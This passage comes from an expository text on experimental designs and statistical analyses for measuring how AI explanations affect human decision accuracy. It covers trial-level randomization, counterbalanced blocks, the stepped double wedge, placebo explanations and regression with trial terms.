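A behavioural value can be larger than the theoretic value. In the invented flight study where 10% of flights are late, the best response is to book every flight, with or without the AI's warnings. The baseline and the benchmark are therefore both 90%, which makes the theoretic value zero. Yet the explanation raised accuracy by 10 points by revealing the base rate. Guo and colleagues regard such results as a sign of poor task design, since simply telling people the base rate could have improved their decisions.

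This warning won't always appear when the framing is incomplete. In the hotel review study, participants lacked an important fact about the AI, but the 10-point gain was well below the maximum possible. Researchers can calculate a benchmark whenever they know the full decision problem, even if they never described it to participants, so they have to check the instructions separately.

The benchmark is even less informative about learning. The ideal reasoner knows from the first trial how signals relate to states, so its expected score on a random case is the same on trial 1 as on trial 50. Participants have had no chance to learn this when they start, which explains part of their early shortfall. Participants in the beer study were told the right answer after every review, but the re-analysis reports one average for the whole session, which doesn't show whether they improved.

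Study B's 3-point average, for example, could come from a gain that appeared only in the second half, as in the invented 40-trial study. Participants would then have obtained none of the possible 20-point gain in the first half and 30% of it in the second, which is much more encouraging than a steady 15%. Guo and colleagues recommend statistical models that adjust for trial order, but these still estimate a single average effect unless they also let the explanation's effect change over time. A fair standard for the early trials would need a different ideal reasoner, who starts with only what the participants know and updates after each outcome.

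The benchmark also can't distinguish learning from copying. If the AI uses only visible features, the ideal reasoner scores the same with and without it. But participants' scores can fall sharply when the AI is removed, as they did in the study of building styles, so a group that nearly matches the ideal reasoner with the AI's help may still have a lot to learn.

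## Designs that separate explanation effects from learning over repeated use

When participants do better with explanations on trial 40, the explanation on the screen may be helping them, or they may be using what they learned from the previous 39. Researchers can tell these two effects apart only by controlling when each participant sees explanations, which they can do in four ways.

- **By participant:** each person sees explanations on every trial or on none.
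- **By trial:** each person sees explanations on a random selection of trials.
- **By counterbalanced blocks:** each person completes one block of trials with explanations and one without, and chance decides the order.
- **By staggered start and stop:** people gain or lose explanations at different, randomly chosen points in the session.

Much of the theory behind these designs is about algorithmic advice and compares people who get advice with people who don't. To apply it to explanations, researchers have to give every group the AI's advice and vary only the explanation.

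### The same explanation under different designs

Suppose people who have never seen an explanation are right on 70% of trials. An explanation raises accuracy by 2 percentage points on the trial where it appears. Explanations also teach people something that raises accuracy on later trials by up to 6 more points, in proportion to the share of their earlier trials that had explanations. Suppose first that they teach a fact about the task, such as which foods are high in fat, which helps on both explained and AI-only trials.

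In a long study that assigns each participant to see explanations always or never, those who see them are right 78% of the time (70 + 2 + 6) and those who don't are right 70% of the time. A hospital deciding whether to show explanations permanently would want to know this 8-point difference.

Now suppose the researchers randomize by trial and explain half the trials. Everyone has seen explanations on about half of their earlier trials, so everyone gets 3 of the 6 points:

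explained trials: 70 + 2 + 3 = 75%

AI-only trials: 70 + 3 = 73%

The measured effect is 2 points. The comparison misses everything people learned, because they also improved on the AI-only trials. Explaining more of the trials doesn't fix this. With explanations on 90% of trials, the two figures would be 77.4% and 75.4%, still 2 points apart.

The result changes if people learn how to read the explanation instead, because that skill helps only in trials that show one. AI-only trials then stay at 70% while explained trials reach 75%, so the measured effect is 5 points. Showing explanations in 90% of trials would raise the measured effect to 7.4 points but leave few AI-only trials for comparison.

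With two long blocks, the difference in the first block is 8 points under either assumption. If people have learned a fact about the task, those who lose their explanations at the halfway point still know it. They start the second block at 76%, while the people who have just gained explanations start at 72%, and both groups average about 74% over the whole block. A researcher who averages the two blocks will therefore report an effect of about 4 points.

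| Assignment | Measured effect if people learn a fact about the task | Measured effect if people learn to read the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| By participant | 8 | 8 |
| By trial, half explained | 2 | 5 |
| Two counterbalanced blocks, averaged | about 4 | about 6 |
| Staggered, always compared with never | 8 | 8 |

The 2-point result correctly measures how much one more explanation helps someone who has already seen many, but it is a wrong estimate of what explanations do for people who always have them.

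Assigning each participant to a single condition gives the correct total effect, but it can't show which kind of learning produced that effect. Even if a trend over trials showed that the benefit grew, it wouldn't show whether the benefit would last without the explanations.

### How randomizing by trial misleads

Randomizing by trial compares each person with themselves, so differences in ability between people add little noise. But the usual analysis assumes that an explanation on one trial doesn't affect any other trial. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) calculates the error this assumption can cause for three ways that people might change as they see more AI advice.

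In the first, which they call calibrated reliance, people gradually get better at following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. They improve only on trials where they see the advice. The long-run error is then

−(1 − p) × β

where p is the share of trials with advice and β is the full benefit of what people learn. With p = 0.5 and β = 6 points, the error is −3, which turns the true 8 points into 5, as in the table's last column.

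The error is smaller in short studies because people have less time to learn. In Wang and Baiocchi's model, exposure builds up gradually. If each trial closes a tenth of the remaining gap, always seeing explanations would beat never seeing them by an average of 6.1 points over 30 trials. Showing explanations on a random half of the trials would give an estimate of 4.0 points.

Their other two models are automation bias, where people increasingly agree with the AI whether or not it is right, and alert fatigue, where they agree less after seeing it make mistakes. If the AI is better than chance, randomizing by trial understates the long-run benefit of advice under automation bias and overstates it under alert fatigue. The overstatement arises because people who always see the advice see more of its errors, and so lose more trust, than people who see it half the time.

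These two models assume that people are as likely to agree with wrong advice as with right advice. In the models, growing automation bias therefore makes decisions more accurate whenever the AI is more accurate than chance. It may not do so for people who can already spot some of the AI's errors. The models show that a study's results can be biased in either direction, but they are a poor guide to the size of that bias in a real study.

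Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, had made a similar argument about judges who see a computer-generated risk score before deciding whether to detain a defendant. They modelled how a judge's chance of following a score that conflicts with her own view might depend on her earlier cases:

- Under **treatment exposure**, she follows the score more often if a larger share of her earlier cases came with one. People like to decide consistently, so a judge who rarely sees a score may ignore it even when she has it.
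- Under **capacity constraint**, she follows it less often after seeing many high-risk predictions, because she can act on only so many.
- Under **low trust**, she follows it less often after seeing it make errors.

Raji and Liu then imagined two identical judges with equal numbers of cases. In one experiment, each judge sees the score for half of her cases. In the other, one judge always sees it and the other never does. The total number of cases with a score is the same, but the estimated effects on decisions differ:

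| Model | Effect when randomizing by judge, minus effect when randomizing by case |
|---|---|
| Treatment exposure | a × d / 2 |
| Capacity constraint | −a × d × h / 2 |
| Low trust | −a × d × e / 2 |

Here a is how strongly past experience changes the judge's willingness to follow the score, d is the average difference between the recommended decisions and her own, h is the share of high-risk predictions, and e is the score's error rate. Suppose full exposure raises a judge's chance of following a conflicting score from 30% to 70%, and following every recommendation would raise the detention rate by 20 points. Randomizing by case would then show a rise of 10 points, and randomizing by judge would show a rise of 14.

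Similarly, someone who sees explanations on only some trials may settle on a way of working that doesn't need them, and then ignore them when they appear.

A statistical check for influence between cases can miss this problem. In an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge saw risk scores only for even-numbered cases. Imai and colleagues, who ran the experiment, looked for spillover from earlier cases with a test that reshuffles the order in which the judge saw scores. They found no significant effect. Raji and Liu point out that reshuffling leaves the overall share of cases with scores unchanged. The test therefore can't detect any effect of that share on the judge.

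They also used the Dane County data to simulate several judges who behave as the models assume. Changing how the scores were divided between judges changed the estimated effect by a factor of up to ten for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The simulation shows how large the error could be if judges behave this way, but not that the real judge did.

Randomizing by trial works well when learning from one trial doesn't help with the others. The nutrition experiments described earlier came close to meeting this condition by randomizing separate facts, since someone who learns that avocados are fatty learns little about soybeans.

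### What counterbalanced blocks cancel out

Practice and tiredness affect the second block whichever condition comes first, so reversing the order for half the participants cancels them out. It cancels carry-over only if carry-over is equal in the two orders. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, express the problem in three lines:

difference in the first block = true effect

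difference in the second block = true effect + g

average of the two = true effect + g / 2

The carry-over gap, g, is the carry-over from starting without explanations minus the carry-over from starting with them. Even a large carry-over causes no bias if it changes both groups' second-block scores by the same amount. In the invented study, where people learn a fact about the task, g is about −8 points, so averaging the blocks halves the estimated effect.

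Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, note that researchers can't verify beforehand that carry-over will be equal. Participants also switch conditions for the second block, so the study can't show how people would perform by then if they had always or never had explanations. One remedy Ho and Min discuss is a washout period, a gap between blocks that lets the earlier treatment wear off. This makes sense for a drug that leaves the body, and a break may also relieve tiredness, but participants are unlikely to forget a useful fact during it.

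Researchers often test for a carry-over gap and average the blocks if they don't find one. Liu and Zhang show that this is unsafe because the test usually has less power than the test for the treatment effect. In a survey experiment with 453 people, researchers had an 80% chance of detecting a treatment effect of 0.20 on a three-point scale, but a carry-over gap had to be 0.34 for the same chance of detection. If they averaged the blocks whenever they didn't detect a gap, their 95% confidence intervals could contain the true effect as little as 43% of the time.

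Using only the first block avoids the bias but costs precision. In the same survey, the standard error was 0.070 with the first block alone and 0.033 with both. Liu and Zhang therefore still favour using both blocks, provided that researchers argue from the subject matter that the gap should be small and report how large it would have to be to overturn the result:

smallest gap that removes significance = 2 × (1 − 1.96 / |t|) × average effect

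Here t is the average effect divided by its standard error. If t is 6, the gap would have to be 1.35 times the average effect. In eight papers that Liu and Zhang examined, the estimated gap was typically about 0.35 times the effect, but it would have had to be about 1.17 times the effect.

That is reassuring for political surveys, which most of this research studies, but less so for studies of explanations, which often work by teaching people something they can use later. The formula also addresses only whether an effect exists, not how large it is. If carry-over shrinks an effect from 8 points to 4, the result can still be highly significant even though the estimate is half the true size.

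*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) provides a real example. Its 128 participants looked at seven charts showing how various AI systems reach their predictions. Everyone saw the charts in two blocks, once alone and once with an explanatory text by a language model, and the order of the blocks was random. Participants rated their understanding and trust on five-point scales. The study compared charts with and without text, so it had no AI-only condition in the sense used here. The second-block figures below are derived from the published averages.

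| | Gain from the text, first block | Gain from the text, second block | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Trust | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.26 |

The understanding ratings show no sign of a carry-over gap. People gained more from the text when it came second (0.46 points) than when it came first (0.25), and Truss and colleagues suggest that people benefited from first trying to interpret the charts alone. But ratings were about 0.1 points higher in the second block both with and without the text. That general rise is enough to produce the difference, because it adds to the apparent gain when the text comes second and subtracts from it when the text comes first.

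The evidence for the trust result is weaker. The gain in the first block could easily be due to chance (interval −0.13 to 0.32), so the evidence for an effect depends on people who had seen both versions. They may have rated the text more favourably because they could compare it with the bare chart, which most real users would never do. The difference between the blocks could also be due to chance, since a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

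Carry-over between sessions is sometimes small. Pesenti and colleagues found that an AI's accuracy in one session had no detectable effect on how much people agreed with it in the next.

### Four effects instead of one

The staggered design comes from research on repeated treatments. *Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation* (Basse, Ding and Toulis, 2019) gives the example of households that received monthly reports on their energy use. The first report reduced consumption, but the effect shrank after a few more reports. Basse and colleagues separated the effect of the current treatment from the effect of having received it before. Wang and Baiocchi adapted this approach to AI advice and added two more effects.

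In an explanation study, the four effects compare average accuracy on the same trial, t, after four different histories:

- **Always:** explanations on every trial up to and including t.
- **Never:** no explanations up to and including t.
- **Start:** the first explanation appears on trial t.
- **Stop:** explanations on every trial before t, but not on t.

Writing Y for accuracy on trial t, the effects are:

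| Effect | Formula | If people learn a fact about the task | If people learn to read the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Y(always) − Y(never) | 8 | 8 |
| Immediate | Y(start) − Y(never) | 2 | 2 |
| Habituation | Y(always) − Y(start) | 6 | 6 |
| Skilling | Y(stop) − Y(never) | 6 | 0 |

The first three are linked, because Y(start) cancels when the immediate and habituation effects are added:

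global = immediate + habituation

Only the skilling effect distinguishes the two kinds of learning in the invented study. A positive value means that people do better after losing explanations than if they had never had them, and a negative value means that they have come to depend on them. The AI's advice stays on the screen throughout, whereas the post-tests described earlier remove the AI as well. Someone who has learned which of the AI's answers to distrust could therefore show a positive skilling effect but gain nothing in a post-test.

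The signs of the effects can suggest what to change. If the immediate effect is negative and habituation is positive, explanations hinder people at first but help them with experience. Wang and Baiocchi suggest letting people practise before they make real decisions, or making the display easier to learn. If the immediate effect is positive and habituation is negative, the benefit fades with use. People may have begun to accept everything or to ignore everything. The signs can't distinguish between these, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing people. Refresher training, or offering help only on the decisions where people need it, could work in both cases.

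The four effects can also explain why a benefit changes over a session:

global effect on trial t − global effect on trial 1 = (immediate effect on trial t − immediate effect on trial 1) + habituation effect on trial t

In the robot cooking game described earlier, explanations helped only in the first round, apparently because the control group had learned the task by the second. Someone who got their first explanation in the second round would presumably have gained little from it, so the immediate effect had fallen. If people had instead stopped reading the explanations, the immediate effect could have stayed the same while habituation turned negative. A study that only compares people who always get explanations with people who never do can't distinguish these cases.

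### The stepped double wedge

Wang and Baiocchi's design for measuring all four effects, the stepped double wedge, divides the session into periods and randomly assigns each person a schedule. With four periods, there are eight schedules (E marks a period with explanations).

| Schedule | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | – | – | – |
| Start in period 4 | – | – | – | E |
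| Start in period 3 | – | – | E | E |
| Start in period 2 | – | E | E | E |
| Always | E | E | E | E |
| Stop in period 4 | E | E | E | – |
| Stop in period 3 | E | E | – | – |
| Stop in period 2 | E | – | – | – |

The staggered starts and the staggered stops each form a wedge. Medical researchers already use stepped wedge trials, which have only the staggered starts.

Researchers estimate the effects in period 3 by comparing the averages of four groups in that period. The "always" group includes people on the always schedule and those who will stop in period 4, since their histories are identical so far. The "never" group likewise includes people on the never schedule and those who will start in period 4. The other two groups are the people who start in period 3 and those who stop in period 3. Everyone has had the same amount of practice at the task, so general improvement cancels out.

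The estimates are unbiased under four assumptions, which translate to explanation studies as follows.

1. **Random assignment.** Chance alone determines each person's schedule.
2. **No influence between participants.** This is plausible for strangers working online. Doctors in the same hospital may discuss the explanations, in which case researchers should assign whole departments or hospitals to schedules.
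3. **No anticipation.** People's decisions don't depend on explanations they have yet to see. Someone who knows that explanations will start in period 3 might put in less effort until then.
4. **No effect except through the decision.** The explanation can change the outcome only by changing what the participant decides. This holds automatically when the outcome is whether the answer was correct.

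The no-anticipation assumption is hard to satisfy in practice because people need instructions on how to read an explanation. Instructing everyone at the start reveals that explanations are coming, while waiting until explanations begin interrupts only some participants. Researchers could reduce this imbalance by giving everyone a short break between periods and instructing those who need it during the break.

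Wang and Baiocchi also assume a fixed algorithm that gives a single recommendation. A chatbot that adapts its explanations to each user breaks this assumption, because the explanation changes along with the person.

One extension of their method estimates the benefit of advice on decisions where seeing the advice makes people switch to the AI's answer. It fits explanations poorly because it assumes that advice never makes anyone switch away from the AI's answer, and a good explanation should make people switch away when the AI is wrong.

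### What the double wedge costs

A double wedge with T periods has 2T schedules, so it needs at least 2T participants, and useful estimates require many more. Wang and Baiocchi derive how to divide participants among the schedules to minimize the worst-case total error. For 100 people and five periods, their formula assigns about 15 people to the never schedule, 12 to the always schedule, 10 to 12 to each schedule that starts partway through, and 7 to 9 to each schedule that stops partway through.

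Fewer participants remain on an unbroken schedule as the session goes on. In this example, the share who contribute to the estimate of the global effect falls from 83% in the second period to 27% in the last. A study that assigns explanations by participant uses data from every participant in every period.

The table shows how many people the invented study would need for an 80% chance of detecting each effect using data from the last of five periods. These numbers are based on eight trials per period and accuracies that vary between people by 16 points, mostly because each person's accuracy is calculated from only eight answers.

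| Effect | True size in points | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 8 | about 460 |
| Habituation | 6 | about 900 |
| Skilling | 6 | about 1,000 |
| Immediate | 2 | about 7,500 |

A study that assigned conditions by participant would need about 125 people to detect the global effect. Combining estimates from several periods would reduce the number of people the double wedge needs, but it would still be an inefficient way to measure the global effect alone.

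Compared with randomizing by trial, the double wedge removes bias but adds noise. Wang and Baiocchi simulated both to see which came closer to the true global effect. Under calibrated reliance, the double wedge did better with more than about 1,250 decision-makers when learning was worth 5 points, and with more than about 260 when it was worth 10. Under alert fatigue, it did better only when the behaviour change was strong and there were more than about 5,800 decision-makers. But a smaller study that randomizes by trial still can't separate the immediate, habituation and skilling effects without further assumptions about how people learn.

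### How often experiments look for change

Wang and Baiocchi also reviewed 274 randomized experiments on algorithmic assistance, from 246 papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. All 274 included people who used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 (19%) examined whether the effect changed with repeated use or lasted after the assistance ended.

| How the experiments assigned assistance | Number |
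|---|---|
| By decision-maker, one condition each | 124 |
| By decision-maker, conditions in turn | 65 |
| By decision, mixed together | 46 |
| By decision, in blocks | 6 |
| By group of decision-makers | 11 |
| Without and then with assistance, or not stated | 22 |

Two of the 11 experiments that assigned groups used a stepped-wedge design. At least 118 of the 274 experiments had people switch between assisted and unassisted decisions in a random order, so the effects of one condition could carry over into the other.

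The count of 51 is approximate. Elicit, an AI research tool, searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the data. One of the researchers then checked the extracted data and changed the entry on repeated use for 36 experiments. This check would not have caught relevant papers that Elicit had screened out. The review also covers assistance in general, so it doesn't show how many studies of explanations look for change.

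The median experiment had 89 decision-makers who made 28 decisions each, far too few for a five-period double wedge. The smallest double wedge has two periods and four schedules: always, never, start halfway and stop halfway. It is a counterbalanced block design plus two groups, which provide the "always" and "never" histories that Ho and Min found missing.

With two periods of 20 trials, this version would need about 440 people to detect the habituation and skilling effects if explanations teach a fact about the task. The longer periods distort the estimates, because people who start seeing explanations halfway through learn during the second period, and the stop group's advantage fades. The immediate effect would come out at about 4 points instead of 2, and the habituation and skilling effects at about 4 instead of 6.

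## Controls and analyses within a single study

Few researchers can recruit the hundreds of people that even the smallest double wedge requires. Most compare two groups in a single session, one that sees only the AI's output and one that also sees explanations. They can still remove some confounds one at a time and choose an analysis that detects learning they couldn't prevent.

### Practice and tutorials

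With practice trials, the fastest learning happens before measurement begins, but a few trials rarely complete the learning. If each trial closes a tenth of the remaining gap between a beginner and a fully practised participant, the six practice reviews in the beer study would close 47% of the original gap, and 20 would close 88%. Practice also hides any benefit that explanations give complete beginners.

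Both groups need the same amount of practice, each with the display it will use later. A lesson that only the explanation group receives is a confound, because lessons can improve accuracy on their own. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, tested this with people trying to spot fake hotel reviews. Some read guidelines taken from scientific papers, for example that fake reviews tend to contain more superlatives. Others judged ten reviews and, after each one, saw the true answer, the AI's answer, and coloured highlights on the words the AI's answer was based on.

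Participants then judged new reviews without help and got about 60% right, compared with 86% for the AI. Every tutorial group did better than people with no training, but the difference was significant for only two types of tutorial. The tutorials didn't differ significantly from one another, so these results don't show that those two were the best.

When trained people also had help on the screen, their accuracy rose above 70%, which was not much better than the best results in Lai and Tan's earlier study without tutorials. But trained people could do about that well with coloured highlights alone, without seeing the AI's answer. Training can therefore change how much each additional kind of help adds, so it is a moderator as well as a possible confound.

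### Comprehension checks

A short quiz can catch participants who have misunderstood the task. If they take it before using the AI, the AI cannot affect who passes. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had everyone complete mandatory checks before playing three bargaining games with an AI's help.

Excluding participants who fail a comprehension quiz can bias the results if the quiz comes after the explanations. Suppose an AI-only group and an explanation group each have 100 people. In each group, 60 understand the instructions and are right on 80% of trials, while the other 40 don't understand them and are right on 60%. The explanation teaches 20 of those 40 enough to pass the quiz, but doesn't change anyone's answers. If the researchers drop everyone who fails, they keep 60 AI-only participants who average 80% and 80 participants with explanations who average 75%. The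 explanation appears to lower accuracy by 5 points, though its true effect is zero.

*Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions* (Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues, 2023) ran this risk. Participants received an unfavourable decision from an AI, such as having their belongings left out of a shared store, and then an explanation. At the end, they answered a question that tested whether they had understood the situation, such as what the AI's goal was. The researchers discarded 34 of 379 responses for wrong answers. The real explanations showed what the AI was trying to achieve, so they could have helped people answer correctly. The groups were similar in size after these exclusions, which is mildly reassuring.

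Passing a quiz also doesn't make an incomplete framing complete, since the quiz can only test what the instructions cover.

### Randomised case order

When cases come in a fixed order, researchers can't tell learning from a change in difficulty, as with the beer reviews. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught people two chess tactics with up to ten practice puzzles, followed by five test puzzles. All participants got the same puzzles in the same order, so comparing the groups' total scores is fair. But if the effect of explanations had grown over the puzzles, the cause would have been unclear, because the explanations might have suited the later puzzles best.

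Giving each participant a different random order solves this problem. Participants still learn and tire, but researchers can measure the change over trials. Some participants will still see most of the AI's errors early on by chance. Researchers can limit this by spreading the errors evenly over blocks, as in the biography study.

### Placebo explanations

An explanation adds information to the screen, but it also adds length, takes up time and gives an impression of careful reasoning. By adding a third group that sees placebo explanations, researchers can split the explanation effect in two:

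(real explanation − AI-only) = (placebo − AI-only) + (real explanation − placebo)

The final difference is the effect of the explanation's content. The randomly highlighted words in the hotel review study were this kind of placebo, and they added 7 points, compared with 10 for real highlights.

*A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) found that most studies used a baseline with no explanation, and cited a proposal to use placebo explanations instead. It is better to use both, because with only a placebo group, researchers can't measure the effect of adding an explanation to the AI's output. Placebos are still fairly rare, according to *Beyond Satisfaction*, though earlier studies had found that they can make people agree with an AI more or trust it when they shouldn't.

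Zehtabi and colleagues used the sentence "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated" as a placebo explanation because earlier work had found evidence for placebo effects in AI experiments. For example, *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) tested whether merely telling people that a system adapts to them changes their ratings and performance. The short real explanation stated how much worse the overall result would be if the participant got what they wanted. The full version also listed who would gain and lose. The 207 participants, all computer science students, rated their satisfaction with the decision from 1 to 5 before and after the explanation. The table shows the changes from the average initial rating across all three groups.

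| Decision | Placebo | Short explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to put in a shared store | +0.06 | +0.68 | +1.25 |
| Who does which task | −0.16 | +0.91 | +0.80 |
| Where wedding guests sit | +0.26 | +1.04 | +1.40 |
| Which stops each vehicle makes | −0.10 | +0.49 | +0.78 |

The placebo barely changed people's satisfaction, so getting a reply and answering the same question twice can't account for the gains. But the placebo was an unconvincing apology for having no reasons, which people rated between 1.6 and 2.2 out of 5 as an explanation. A more plausible sentence with no more information might have raised satisfaction too.

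The chess study suggests that it would. When players made a wrong move in practice, the program recommended a better one and, in two of the three groups, explained it. One of these groups got a placebo explanation, "This move is the most advantageous", which players already knew from the recommendation. The other got real explanations, for instance that the move attacked the king and rook at once. Players found the two kinds about equally satisfying, so a satisfaction survey alone would have missed that those who got real explanations scored higher on the test.

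Researchers can also use a real explanation written for a different case as a control. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), participants judged how large an AI's error was. Everyone saw the case's features and how much each had contributed to the prediction, and some also saw a written explanation.

| Written explanation | Answers | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 45.0% | 3.81 |
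| For this case | 240 | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| For a different case | 240 | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The real text clearly raised confidence (p = 0.002), and the mismatched text probably did too (p = 0.051). Neither detectably changed accuracy, but the experiment was too small to show that real explanations don't help. The interval for their effect on the odds of a correct answer runs from 0.68 to 2.28 times, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 36% to 65%. Mismatched explanations can also mislead, so if real ones had done better, part of the difference might have come from harm done by the mismatched ones.

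### Whether participants read the explanation

An explanation can seem ineffective when participants simply haven't read it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* identified this problem after data collection. Its analysis covers 283 people who did the university drop-out task. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. Depending on the condition, the suggestion came with highlights, a bar chart, a text or no explanation.

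In a later round of the study, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside one explanation. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction. In 45% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

The hidden attention test was harsh, though, because it came in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer and people had the least reason to be attentive. People generally spent only 54% as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

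Time on the screen is an imperfect measure too. Compared with no explanation, people took 1.9 times as long with highlights, 3.2 times as long with the bar chart and 4.0 times as long with the text, though all three contained the same kind of information. Final accuracy was 75% when people took less than two seconds and 67% when they took more than 20. People probably take longer over difficult cases, so this difference doesn't show that reading is useless.

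The explanations that took longest to read also changed people's answers most often. When the AI disagreed with people's first answer, the odds that they switched were 6.5 times as high with the text as with no explanation. But people with no experience of AI who saw the text switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. They may well have read the text, but it persuaded them without helping them tell good advice from bad.

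Dropping everyone who didn't read the explanations would introduce self-selection, because the AI-only group has no explanation to skip and would keep its careless members. It is safer to compare everyone as assigned, as in the puzzle study, and then estimate the effect on readers:

effect on readers = effect on everyone assigned to see explanations / share who read them

If explanations raise accuracy by 1 point on average and a quarter of people read them, the average effect on readers is 4 points. This assumes that an unread explanation has no effect, which the placebo results give reason to doubt. Zhu and colleagues made a similar adjustment for people who chose not to use the AI. They divided an average gain of 0.028 by the 65% who used it and got 0.043. They acknowledge that the larger figure also includes benefits from other players' use of the AI.

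### Adding trial number to the analysis

A mixed regression can estimate the explanation effect while allowing for differences between people, cases and trials. For a study with two groups, it could be:

log-odds of a correct answer = b₀ + b₁E + b₂t + person + case

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). It is zero at 50%, and between 50% and 60% each percentage point adds about 0.04. E is 1 for participants with explanations and 0 for AI-only participants. t is the trial number minus its average, so b₁ is the explanation effect at the average trial.

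The person term allows some participants to be more accurate than others, and keeps the analysis from treating one person's 40 answers as answers from 40 people. The case term does the same for difficult and easy cases, which matters because researchers usually want to draw conclusions about more than the cases they chose. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) re-analysed the data of Bansal and colleagues in this way. People with an AI still outperformed both people alone and the AI alone on beer and book reviews, but no longer did so on law-school questions.

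The trial term, b₂, captures learning or tiredness that all groups share. If everyone completes the same number of trials, random assignment already cancels this out, and the term mainly reduces noise. The term matters more when one group completes more trials than another, because that group's average then includes more late answers.

But b₂ gives both groups the same rate of learning. The table shows the result for the invented 40-trial study, in percentages rather than log-odds to keep the arithmetic simple.

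| | First 20 trials | Last 20 trials |
|---|---|---|
| AI-only, true accuracy | 70% | 76% |
| With explanations, true accuracy | 70% | 82% |
| AI-only, fitted with one trial term | 68.5% | 77.5% |
| With explanations, fitted with one trial term | 71.5% | 80.5% |
| True explanation effect | 0 | 6 |
| Fitted explanation effect | 3 | 3 |

The regression credits everyone with 9 points of learning, the average of 6 and 12, and reports a constant explanation effect of 3 points. The faster learning in the explanation group has disappeared. To detect it, researchers need to add a condition-by-trial term, b₃Et, which makes the explanation effect depend on the trial:

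explanation effect on trial t = b₁ + b₃t

When t is −½ in the first half and ½ in the second, b₁ is 3 points and b₃ is 6, which gives the correct effects of 0 and 6.

This term is harder to estimate than an average effect. If most of the noise comes from single answers, the change in the explanation effect between halves has twice the standard error of the average effect, so detecting it takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. The regression should also allow the learning rate to vary between people. Otherwise, a few unusually fast learners in one group can look like strong evidence about the explanation. If people improve quickly and then level off, separate terms for blocks of trials fit better than a straight line.

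### A large study with one trial term

The October 2026 experiment in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the uses and limits of a single trial term. Its 1,277 participants completed 14,789 trials in which they tried to distinguish human-written texts from AI-written ones. Six groups saw explanations that listed features to look for without giving a verdict. A seventh saw only the text and had no AI help, so it was not an AI-only group. The table gives estimated accuracy for five of the seven groups, with the average number of trials each person completed.

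| Explanation | Texts by people | Texts by AI | Overall | Trials per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (text only) | 55.0% | 45.4% | 50.2% | 18 |
| From an untrained model | 59.9% | 42.4% | 51.2% | 14 |
| Trained on people's preferences | 62.9% | 44.9% | 54.0% | 10 |
| Trained on a language model's decisions | 61.9% | 48.3% | 55.2% | 11 |
| Trained on people's decisions | 66.7% | 60.8% | 63.8% | 12 |

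The regression had terms for participant, text, condition and trial number. It also let the effect of each condition differ between texts written by people and texts written by AI. This mattered because the untrained model's explanations raised accuracy by about 5 points on texts by people and seem to have lowered it by 3 on texts by AI, a difference that can't be seen in the overall gain of 1 point.

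The analysis included no similar term to let the effect of each condition change over trials. The only trial term was 0.002 per trial (interval −0.001 to 0.004, p = 0.17), or roughly half a percentage point over ten trials. Including trial number was sensible because people could stop at any time and the text-only group completed more trials than most groups. With a slope this small, though, the adjustment would have changed the comparison between groups by only a fraction of a percentage point.

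Some participants could have learned even though the average slope was small. Those who saw explanations trained on human decisions contributed about a quarter of the trials. If only they had improved, by 0.008 per trial, their accuracy would have risen by nearly 4 points over 20 trials, but the average slope would still have been about 0.002. A condition-by-trial term could have tested for this.

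A trial term can't correct for two other features of the study. People who stay for 30 trials may differ from those who leave after five, and the person term removes only stable differences in their accuracy. The website also didn't offer all seven conditions at the same time, so some groups may have attracted different visitors. The lead of more than 8 points over every other condition is probably too large for this to explain, but the smaller differences in the table are less certain.

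### When AI help always comes second

If everyone works alone first and with an AI second, the effects of practice and tiredness get mixed up with the AI's effect. Practice caused the same problem in the invented study, where group B got explanations only from the halfway point. A trial term can't separate these effects, because all the trials with the AI come after the trials without it.

Riedl and Weidmann faced this problem with data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. Accuracy rose by an estimated 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. The original experiment had also randomly assigned some people to work alone twice before using the AI. These people did slightly worse the second time, which suggests that they got tired rather than learned. The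 main analysis had therefore slightly underestimated the AI's benefit. For example, if people's accuracy when working alone falls from 55% to 54%, and people with AI reach 75%, the AI's benefit is 21 points instead of 20.

The correction assumes that people would have tired equally with and without the AI, but talking with an AI may be more or less tiring than working alone. To apply this method to explanations, researchers would need a group like A in the invented study, which stayed AI-only throughout.

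### When a test for learning finds nothing

Zhu and colleagues had 81 groups of three people play three bargaining games, each with a different form of AI help. The order was random, with 13 to 15 groups in each of the six possible orders. The researchers scored each group by its gain as a share of the largest possible gain.

| Game | Average score |
|---|---|
| First | 0.556 |
| Second | 0.557 |
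| Third | 0.611 |

One study found no significant difference between the first and second games (p = 0.985), the second and third (p = 0.068) or the first and third (p = 0.096). It correctly concluded that there was no significant learning or tiredness, but this doesn't rule out learning.

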